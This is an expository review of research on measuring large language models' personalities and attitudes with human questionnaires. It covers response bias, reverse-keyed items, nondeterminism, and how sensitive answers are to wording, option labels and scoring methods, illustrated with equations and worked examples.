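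In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had answered online. They subtracted each respondent's score on the recoded reverse-keyed items from the score on the forward-keyed ones. The difference averaged close to zero for people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, larger than for 89% of people, and about 1.5 for the other two models. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

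In a second experiment, the researchers had the same models answer as a range of personas, much as Serapio-García and colleagues did. The answers didn't separate into five traits the way people's answers do. So the evidence is mixed even on whether models can play a coherent character, though GPT-4 came closer to doing so than the two weaker models.

### Separating the trait from the response bias

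*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) extended the check to 56 post-trained models. Of these, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each model counted as one respondent and answered without a persona, in a new conversation for every item. For the open-weight models, the researchers took the most probable answer. They used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, for which they had answers from 20,993 people, and 24 instruments on appetite for risk, which 1,507 people had completed.

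Their statistical model says that respondent $j$'s answer to item $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_i(\theta_j - m) + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_j$ is the respondent's trait level, and $b_j$ is the response bias. The keying $k_i$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. A higher trait level raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive response bias raises the answers to both.

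Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before recoding. With enough items the remainders roughly cancel, leaving $F = \theta + b$ and $R = 2m - \theta + b$. Subtracting one equation from the other isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

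Suppose a model answers an extraversion questionnaire on a 1-to-5 scale, averaging 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Reversing the second average gives 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, so the trait estimate is the mean of 4.2 and 2.4, or 3.3. The response bias is the mean of the unreversed averages minus the scale's midpoint, or 3.9 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.2 and call the model very extraverted, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would report 2.4 and call it introverted.

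| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Response bias | Score from forward items | Score from reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| A consistent extravert | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers 2 to everything | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The two scores always differ by twice the response bias. The 2023 study measured this difference, so GPT-4's difference of 0.6 corresponds to a bias of 0.3, and the other models' 1.5 to a bias of 0.75.

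The last two rows of the table describe real behaviour. Five of the 56 models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, answered all 300 items with the same number. With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, such a model scores exactly 3 on every trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that human averages are also near the middle of the scale, from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits in one sample. A model that ignores the questions can therefore appear to have an ordinary human personality.

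The same method works for tasks that don't ask respondents to agree with statements. In a lottery task, a respondent chooses between a safe and a risky gamble, labelled A and B. If the risky gamble is always B, choosing it could reflect either a taste for risk or a preference for the letter B. If the risky gamble is A in half of the problems, a respondent who likes risk will switch letters to follow it, while one who prefers the letter B will keep choosing B.

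### How much of the difference is response bias?

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high $F$ will have a low $R$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, those with a high $F$ will have a high $R$ as well. In the model above, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait across respondents. Each average has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$, ignoring noise. Dividing the first by the second gives $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of the variance that is due to response bias:

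$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, the bias share was 9% to 16% among people and 81% to 90% among models. Excluding the five models that gave constant answers lowers the models' share only slightly, to about 78% to 87% by the same formula, based on correlations of +0.55 to +0.74.

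Meyer and colleagues also considered whether the models had misread negations, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". Removing those items changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

More capable models have less response bias, but there is little evidence that size itself reduces it. Among the 46 open-weight models, the strength of the bias correlated weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had about twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten proprietary models.

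### Why a one-sided questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often cite a high alpha as evidence that a questionnaire measures something real in a model. Meyer and colleagues tested this across all 29 instruments (five Big Five traits and 24 risk instruments), whose share of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half. Among models, the average correlation between an instrument's items fell as that share rose (r = −0.95). The relationship was weaker among people (r = −0.41).

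The response model explains why. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, because both the trait and the bias move them together. Two items with opposite keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$, because recoding one of them flips the sign of its bias. If a share $p$ of the items on a long questionnaire is reverse-keyed, the average over all pairs is about

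$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

When no items are reverse-keyed, response bias contributes as much to consistency as a trait with the same variance. When a fifth of the items are reversed, 36% of the bias variance still contributes, and when half are reversed, as on a balanced instrument, none does. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas, which measure consistency, were 0.85 to 0.96, a range psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. People's answers remained consistent on balanced instruments, as they should if people really differ in the trait.

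The decline among models held in all ten combinations of settings that the researchers tried. The combinations varied in whether the model saw earlier items, how the researchers extracted its answer, and the order of the options. The decline also held equally for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

The formula also helps interpret the favourable results from 2023. On the 300-item questionnaire, 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so at most about 4% of any variance in response bias could have counted towards the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for it. Those alphas probably reflect real coherence in how a model plays different personas. Their alpha is calculated across one model's responses to 1,250 prompts, while the later study's is calculated across 56 models without personas, so the first can be high even if the second is near zero.

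### What if the models share the same trait level?

The bias share is a ratio of variances between models, so it can be high for two different reasons. Suppose three models all have an agreeableness of 4, with response biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their reverse averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The correlation is +1 and the bias share is 100%, but all three models agree with the kind statements much more than with the unkind ones, so it would be correct to call them agreeable. Now suppose all three have a trait level of 3 instead, so that keying makes no difference to their answers. The bias share is again 100%. Alpha has the same problem. On a balanced questionnaire, it drops to zero whenever the respondents have equal trait levels, however coherent each one's answers are.

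Post-training could quite plausibly give models similar trait levels, since developers all train their assistants to be helpful and polite. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. They also found that post-trained models' scores had shifted towards socially desirable traits compared with those of their base versions. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. One possible reason is that weak models score near the middle on every trait while well-trained models give the desirable answer to every question, so the traits would reflect a single dimension, from incoherent to polished answers.

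Two other results from Meyer and colleagues bear on this, and neither depends on the ratio. The first is that the models' estimates cluster near the midpoint of 3 on all five traits. If the models shared a strongly agreeable and calm disposition, their estimates should be well above 3 for agreeableness and well below 3 for neuroticism. The result counts against a strong shared trait in most of these models, though a modest one is still possible.

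The rating scale may also pull some estimates towards the middle. A model with a trait level of 4 and a response bias of 1.5 would average 5.5 on forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. With $F = 5$ and $R = 3.5$, the trait estimate is 3.75 instead of 4. The effect is largest for the models with the strongest bias, but it is too small here to make a very agreeable model look neutral.

The second result is the gap between each model's forward and reverse scores, which doesn't depend on other models. Meyer and colleagues compared the two scores on the 14 instruments with enough items of both kinds. The average strength of the response bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across individual models. For the average person it was 0.09. The human figure somewhat understates individual bias, because averaging thousands of respondents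 cancels out opposite leanings, whereas each model was measured separately. Still, a typical open-weight model's profile depends heavily on whether it answers the forward or reverse items, and a shared trait level can't explain that.

So the 81% to 90% figure supports the claim that when two models score differently on a questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items, the most likely reason is a difference in response bias. The figure alone doesn't show that models have no traits. The midpoint estimates and the gaps within each model make that stronger claim more plausible for small open-weight models, but much less so for the best proprietary ones.

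### The response bias is a tendency too

Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was stable in direction and strength, most of all within a single questionnaire and less so between questionnaires and tasks. They therefore go too far in one respect when they conclude in their abstract that psychological profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". A model that reliably chooses the upper end of a scale has an answer tendency, although it is a mistake to call that tendency extraversion. Knowing about it is useful if the model is going to grade essays or rate job applicants.

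The source of the bias is unclear. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users that post-training can produce, is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should make nearly all the models lean towards agreement, and they lean in both directions. Meyer and colleagues also rule out social desirability, arguing that it would appear as trait variance. That holds only if models differ in how strongly they prefer desirable answers. If the preference is equally strong in all of them, it shifts the average trait level without changing the variance.

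Some apparent response bias may be a reaction to the content of the items, many of which assume the respondent has a body or a social life. A model could disagree with "I love large parties" because it doesn't go to parties, and with "I prefer to be alone" because it is never alone or in company. The equation would give a strong bias towards disagreement, although both answers were sensible. Another model might play a sociable human when answering the same items. If this happens often, part of the measured response bias is a difference in how models interpret questions about themselves.

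One of the risk tasks, a set of choices between described gambles, has a similar weakness. The position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Many people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and a respondent who did this would seem to prefer one position.

### How this fits with the word ratings

Little is left on a questionnaire once response bias is removed. At first sight, this conflicts with the repeatable model-by-item effects that Kriegmair and Wulff found in ten models' word ratings, where models seem to differ in how they judge particular words. Wulff co-wrote both papers.

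The two studies divide up the answers differently. On a balanced questionnaire, a difference in trait level is a special kind of model-by-item effect. A model that is more extraverted than the others will be above the consensus on every forward-keyed item and below it on every reverse-keyed one. Writing $\bar\theta$ for the average trait level of the panel, the model-by-item effect $d_{ij}$ splits into two parts:

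$$d_{ij} = k_i(\theta_j - \bar\theta) + s_{ij}$$

The first part follows the keying, and the second, $s_{ij}$, is specific to the item. A model might agree more than others with "I love large parties" and less than others with "I talk to a lot of people". Both items are forward-keyed, so the two differences could recur in every run and still cancel out in the extraversion score. Meyer and colleagues' equation has no term for such differences, so they fall into the remainder $e_{ij}$ and average out. The bias share compares the response bias with the first part only.

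If the variance were 0.36 for response bias, 0.04 for the trait and 0.50 for the item-specific part, the bias share would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%, as high as any in the questionnaire study. But the model-by-item effects would have a total variance of 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, more than the response bias. Both published results could therefore be true of the same ten models.

If so, models differ in repeatable ways on particular items, but those differences don't match the traits psychologists found in people. This reading is tentative because the studies also used different models. The word ratings came from models with at least 14 billion parameters, while the questionnaire panel included several with about one billion, some of which ignored the items altogether. The questionnaire study also didn't estimate how much of $e_{ij}$ would recur if the answers were sampled again. Giving a balanced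 questionnaire to the same panel several times, at a temperature above zero, would show how large the item-specific part is.

### Tests made for language models

Sühr and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests designed for AI. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Likewise, a psychological test relies on a theory of what it measures, which its developers have checked for a particular population.

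The formal requirement is *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant for a group $g$ if, among respondents with the same trait level, the answers $X$ have the same distribution inside the group as outside it:

$$P(X \mid \theta, g) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Response bias as large as Meyer and colleagues report violates this condition. At any given trait level, the models' answers are more spread out than people's because their response biases vary more, so a score of 4 doesn't carry the same information about a model as about a person. One weaker version of the condition lets groups differ in their general lean as long as each item is equally sensitive to the trait. Balanced keying can remove a constant lean from a score, but it can't give the items the same meaning for models as for people.

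The proposal also has problems, which Sühr and colleagues describe. Researchers disagree about whether a model is one respondent or a population of possible respondents, and the two main studies in this section took opposite positions. It is also hard to say what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many descend from a few base models. Models also change so fast that a test may be out of date soon after calibration.

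A less drastic remedy is to repair the existing tests. Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five items adapted for language models could cover the intended content adequately, while the original items didn't. But the adapted questionnaire showed almost no differences between models, so better wording alone may not help much if the Big Five are the wrong dimensions. Meyer and colleagues suggest a simpler fix, reversing the answer scale on half of the items without changing their wording, but nobody has tested it yet.

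Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a test designed for language models. Its items are statements about things that assistants do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and about half are reverse-keyed. Contreras gave 240 of these statements to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, and looked for groups of items where models that scored high on one also tended to score high on the others. Contreras found five groups, which didn't correspond to the Big Five, and named them responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

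The results were excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every group and a correlation of at least 0.965 between scores from the two halves of the runs. Response bias also seems to be less of a problem here, since the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was at most 0.22. But this check means little for boldness and verbosity, because Contreras kept only the 100 items that fitted the five groups well, and hardly any of those left in these two were reverse-keyed. Their high alphas could therefore partly reflect response bias. For the other three groups, the test is decent evidence that models give stable descriptions of themselves, and that these differ between models, when the questions concern things they do.

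Even these differences depended on the question format. Contreras also gave the models 60 short scenarios and asked them to choose the response they would be most likely to give. The scenarios covered the same twelve kinds of behaviour as the statements, but the 25 models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

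## How much do answers change when a question is repeated, reworded or rearranged?

Contreras's results illustrate that a model's answers can stay consistent when a question is repeated and still depend heavily on the question's form. Studying that dependence first requires knowing how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same output every time. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and three open-weight models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each. On some tasks, a model's accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions on a logic task, but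 to only half of those on college mathematics.

Rounding is part of the reason a repeated question can get different answers. Processors store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the sum. On a calculator that rounds every result to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. But if the order never changed, the error would be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets identical results.

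The order does change in practice, because providers process many users' requests together in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of a batch affects how the processor splits up long sums. Batch sizes depend on how busy the service is, and the Thinking Machines post, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this the primary reason outputs vary. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's probabilities, which may be enough to change the answer if two words are nearly tied. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

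Reusing stored calculations can also change a model's answers, even when requests are sent one at a time, according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without such speed-ups, its output was always the same. Providers could offer repeatable output too, but this would slow their service. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 by 56%.

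Numerical noise is a minor problem for most questionnaires. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably affects words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1, so a model that puts 99% on "agree" will almost never switch. The noise was also about equally large in different models, so it is unlikely to create a difference between them. It matters more when a model writes at length before answering, because one changed word can alter everything after it. Atil and colleagues found that answers tended to be less stable when outputs were longer.

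### Eight models take two surveys ten times

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two surveys to eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The shorter survey has 18 statements, such as "Most things in the world are good", and scores respondents from 0 to 5 on how good, safe, enticing and alive (purposeful rather than mechanical) they think the world is. The longer one has 42 multiple-choice questions, on topics such as free will and the source of morality, with 119 possible answers in total. Each model took each survey ten times, with a fresh run for every question.

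On the short survey, the models showed repeatable differences within a fairly narrow range. A model's scores varied less across its ten administrations than the average scores varied between models. The models also differed less from one another than people do. Among 5,171 adults, the standard deviation was between 0.73 and 1.15 points, depending on the scale. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, though Claude Opus 5 came close to it on three.

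On the long survey, two answers from the same model to the same question differed 13% of the time, and two answers from different models 22% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A little algebra helps to interpret the gap between 13% and 22%. If model A gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ and model B gives it with probability $q_a$, their rate of disagreement exceeds the average of their two self-disagreement rates by

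$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

Answers from different models must, on average, differ at least as often as repeated answers from the same model, so only the size of the gap between the two rates is informative. Suppose model A answers yes to a question 90% of the time and model B 60% of the time. Two runs of A will give different answers 18% of the time and two runs of B 48% of the time, an average of 33%. A run of A and a run of B will differ 42% of the time. The gap is nine points, the same as in the survey. The typical difference between the models in the survey is therefore real but moderate. If a researcher asks two models a question once each and gets different answers, that is weak evidence that the models differ.

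The average also doesn't show that the models disagreed mostly on a few questions, such as whether morality has a source beyond human beings. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put the interests of the group before those of the individual. For 53 of the 119 possible answers, either every model chose the answer all ten times the questions were asked or no model ever chose it.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also reworded all 18 statements of the short survey. Across 32 averages (eight models on four scales), the original and reworded scores correlated at 0.99 and differed by 0.15 points on average. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on the published survey's exact wording, but weaker evidence that the differences between models remain after rewording. Every model scored highest on "enticing", and a pattern that all models share raises the correlation even if rewording changes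 how the models rank on each scale. The rewording was also mild. "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" became "Taken overall, the world is a dangerous place", and the answer options stayed the same.

Instructions about identity had more effect on the long survey than on the short one. Telling a model "You are an AI agent" or "You are a philosopher" left the short survey's four scores unchanged, and calling it a tax accountant shifted them only slightly. On the long survey, the philosopher prompt moved answers towards a spiritual view of reality, and the accountant prompt moved them towards hierarchical authority. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care shifted more than half of the 119 answers. These prompts change what the model is being asked to do, and a philosopher and an accountant might well answer differently, so the shifts don't count against a model's stability the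 way shifts from rewording would.

A long conversation can also change the scores. For each of six models, the researchers had two copies talk to each other for 60 messages and then take the short survey. Scores rose on all four scales, but the models largely kept their relative order.

### Did post-training make Llama gloomier?

The study also compared the base model Llama 3.1 70B with its post-trained version. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on good, safe and alive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. They caution that they had only one pair to compare.

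The base model's answers may not have reflected much of an outlook. A respondent who picked at random from the six options would average 2.5 on every scale. The human range, one standard deviation either side of the average, is 1.97 to 3.79 for safe and 1.86 to 4.16 for alive, so random answers would fall within both. They would miss the range for good by only 0.12 points. A habit of agreeing would raise the score for alive further, because only one of its five statements is reverse-keyed. The fall in scores could therefore partly reflect a change from vague or agreeable answers to definite ones, such as disagreeing that "The universe needs me for something important".

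### Models that play an assigned person

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked models to answer 68 workplace questions as particular Lithuanian employees, described by profiles that included age, job and education. To test repeatability, they ran 30 profiles 20 times each on 31 models. The *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between profiles rather than between repeats, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models, with a median of 0.87. For 23 models, it matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78.

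Like Serapio-García and colleagues' results for personas, these figures describe how distinct a model's answers are for different assigned characters, not how steady its answers are without one. Suppose two models' answers both have a variance of 0.01 across repeats. If the first model's answers have a variance of 0.09 between employee profiles, its intraclass correlation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90. If the second model gives nearly the same answers for every profile, with a variance of 0.01 between profiles, its correlation is only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50, although both models are equally steady across repeats.

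Telling a model that it is in a particular situation can shift its personality scores, even when the scores barely change across neutral repeats. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that wrap a model in extra instructions and steps. Scores varied very little over five neutral trials. The researchers then told the models, for instance, that they were in a bar or had just lost a job. In some situations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points on a scale that goes up to 60. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points, but it fell by nearly 20 in several situations when the model ran inside the AutoGen framework. A personality profile of a model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

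### Random variation averages out, but a format effect may not

Changing the format of a question can shift every model's answers by the same amount, which leaves the differences between models intact, or it can affect some models more than others, which changes those differences. For example, if models A and B rate their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5, switching from lettered to numbered options could raise both models' ratings equally or raise only A's.

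| | Lettered options | Numbered options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.35 |
| Model B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.25 |
| A minus B | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

In general, the measured difference in format $f$ is

$$\bar y_{Af} - \bar y_{Bf} = (m_A - m_B) + (g_{Af} - g_{Bf}) + \text{noise}$$

where $m$ is a model's average over formats and $g$ is its own reaction to this format, after subtracting any shift that all models share. Here $m_A - m_B$ is 0.1, and the difference in reactions is +0.4 with letters and −0.4 with numbers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each figure in the table averages 100 runs, the noise in a difference is only about 0.08. Two researchers who each used one format would both have a clear result, and their results would contradict each other. A thousand more runs would make each of them more confident and bring them no closer to agreement.

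*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on a set of school science questions.

### Choosing an answer by its letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that option labels accounted for most of the apparent difference between base models. They asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "A", "B" and so on as the next word. They then repeated each question with its options in different orders, using every possible order where that was practical.

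If a question has $k$ options and their order is random, a model that responds only to content will choose the letter A with probability $1/k$. The researchers defined *A-bias* as the excess over this:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

All the models had a substantial bias toward answering A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. The bias was partly toward the letter itself, since it remained when the option labelled A was no longer listed first.

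This bias made larger models falsely appear to have more balanced opinions. The researchers measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the options, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option gets everything and 1 when all get the same. With the options in their original order, entropy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Suppose, for example, that on a two-option question a small model puts 95% on the letter A and a large one puts 60%, whatever the options say. Their entropies are 0.29 and 0.97. Averaged over both orders, each model gives each option 50%, so both entropies are 1. In the real data, too, the base models' adjusted answers were close to uniform on every question, and the trend with size disappeared.

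Post-trained models' adjusted answers varied more from question to question, which suggests that the models were responding to content. Their answers were still closer to an even split across the options than to the US population's answers. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the population, was closer to the population than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. But an even split is reasonable for some questions, such as those about sex or health insurance, because a language model has neither.

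The result also undermined some claims about whose opinions models represent. On opinion surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that nearly every model seemed most similar to whichever groups of people gave the most evenly divided answers. Earlier research had concluded that base models best reflect people with lower incomes and moderate politics, but those groups also gave the most evenly divided answers in the survey that research used.

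Current models choose mostly by content rather than by letter or position. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reshuffled the options of their 42 questions on every call. On a two-option question, a model that always chose the same letter would contradict itself about half the time. Their eight models contradicted themselves 13% of the time on average over all questions. Some of that 13% may still come from a preference for a letter or position, because reshuffling turns such a preference from a consistent lean towards one answer into noise.

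### A values survey in three tones

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared the effects of repetition and prompt wording in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as national pride, abortion and the importance of God. Researchers use these questions to place countries, and lately models, on a two-dimensional cultural map. Each model answered the questions under 30 system prompts, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling it to answer as a human being. Each model also answered the questions ten times under one of these prompts.

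For each model and question, they calculated a noise ratio:

$$\frac{s_{\text{run}} + s_{\text{prompt}}}{s_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers over repeated runs, $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and $s_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means one answer to one prompt can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the panel. The ratio could be calculated in 117 cases. It exceeded 1 in 49 of them, and its median was 0.87.

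| Model | Median noise ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
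| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

The questions differed almost as much as the models. The median ratio was 0.00 for an index of personal autonomy, 0.42 for respect for authority and 1.38 for whether abortion is justifiable. A model can still vary on a question with a low median. The median for the question on homosexuality was only 0.57, largely because four models always gave the highest rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer under 25 of the other 29 prompts. Many of these changes were probably small, since its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

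Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Some of the effect was shared across models. The combative tone, for example, moved the models an average of 0.51 units towards secular values. But because individual models shifted by such different amounts, the distance between two models on the map depends on the tone used.

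The figure of 49 in 117 somewhat overstates the problem. Adding two standard deviations exaggerates their combined effect if the two sources of variation are independent. If both are 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, whereas the standard formula gives $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.36} = 0.85$. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum deliberately, as an upper bound. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio is instead too low, because its settings allowed no variation between runs. The ratio also describes single answers, and an average over all 30 prompts would vary much less.

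These results look less stable than those of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Lopez-Sola and colleagues averaged several statements into each score, made only small changes to their wording and used mostly newer and larger models. Nguyen and Ahmad looked at one question at a time and changed the tone of the whole conversation. Together, the studies suggest that a current model's average over many items is fairly stable under small changes in wording, but its answer to a single contested question may not be.

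### Typos, padding and rankings

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on standard benchmarks after altering the prompts in ways that preserved the correct answer. The alterations included typos, paraphrases and padding with quotation marks or blank lines. For each category of alteration, they took the one that lowered accuracy the most. The average loss across categories and six multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

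The effect of an alteration depends on the model. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8, while paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points and did not lower Llama's. Such differences can reverse a comparison between models, and a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were minor. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. For extra spaces around punctuation and split words, the average correlation in prompts without solved examples was 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to about two such swaps. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the order considerably, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

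For most of the open-weight models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variation in whether an answer was correct. For the two commercial models, the share was more than a quarter. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these shares include run-to-run noise. The questions also all had right answers. A typo can make a mathematics problem harder, but it is less clear why it should change a model's opinion on free will.

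### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. A common method compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, without letting the model write a full response. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", all four probabilities may be tiny, and their order may only weakly predict the answer it would have given.

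One study tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. When answers were scored by the probability the model gave each answer letter, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

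Some sensitivity remained even with better scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the same correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human raters checked a sample of answers from one model per benchmark and found that the answers were either all right or all wrong across the twelve templates for 86% of the easier science questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Templates, like rounding errors, seem to matter most when a model is unsure. Romanou and colleagues had their models write out the letter of an answer, so misleading letter probabilities can't explain the ranking changes they found.

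The objection applies to the census experiment, which relied on letter probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showing that post-trained models' first-word probabilities don't match the answers the models write. This mismatch is less of a problem for base models, because a letter is a natural way to continue a prompt that ends in "Answer:". The finding that base models had little preference among the options is therefore more reliable than the corresponding figures for assistants.

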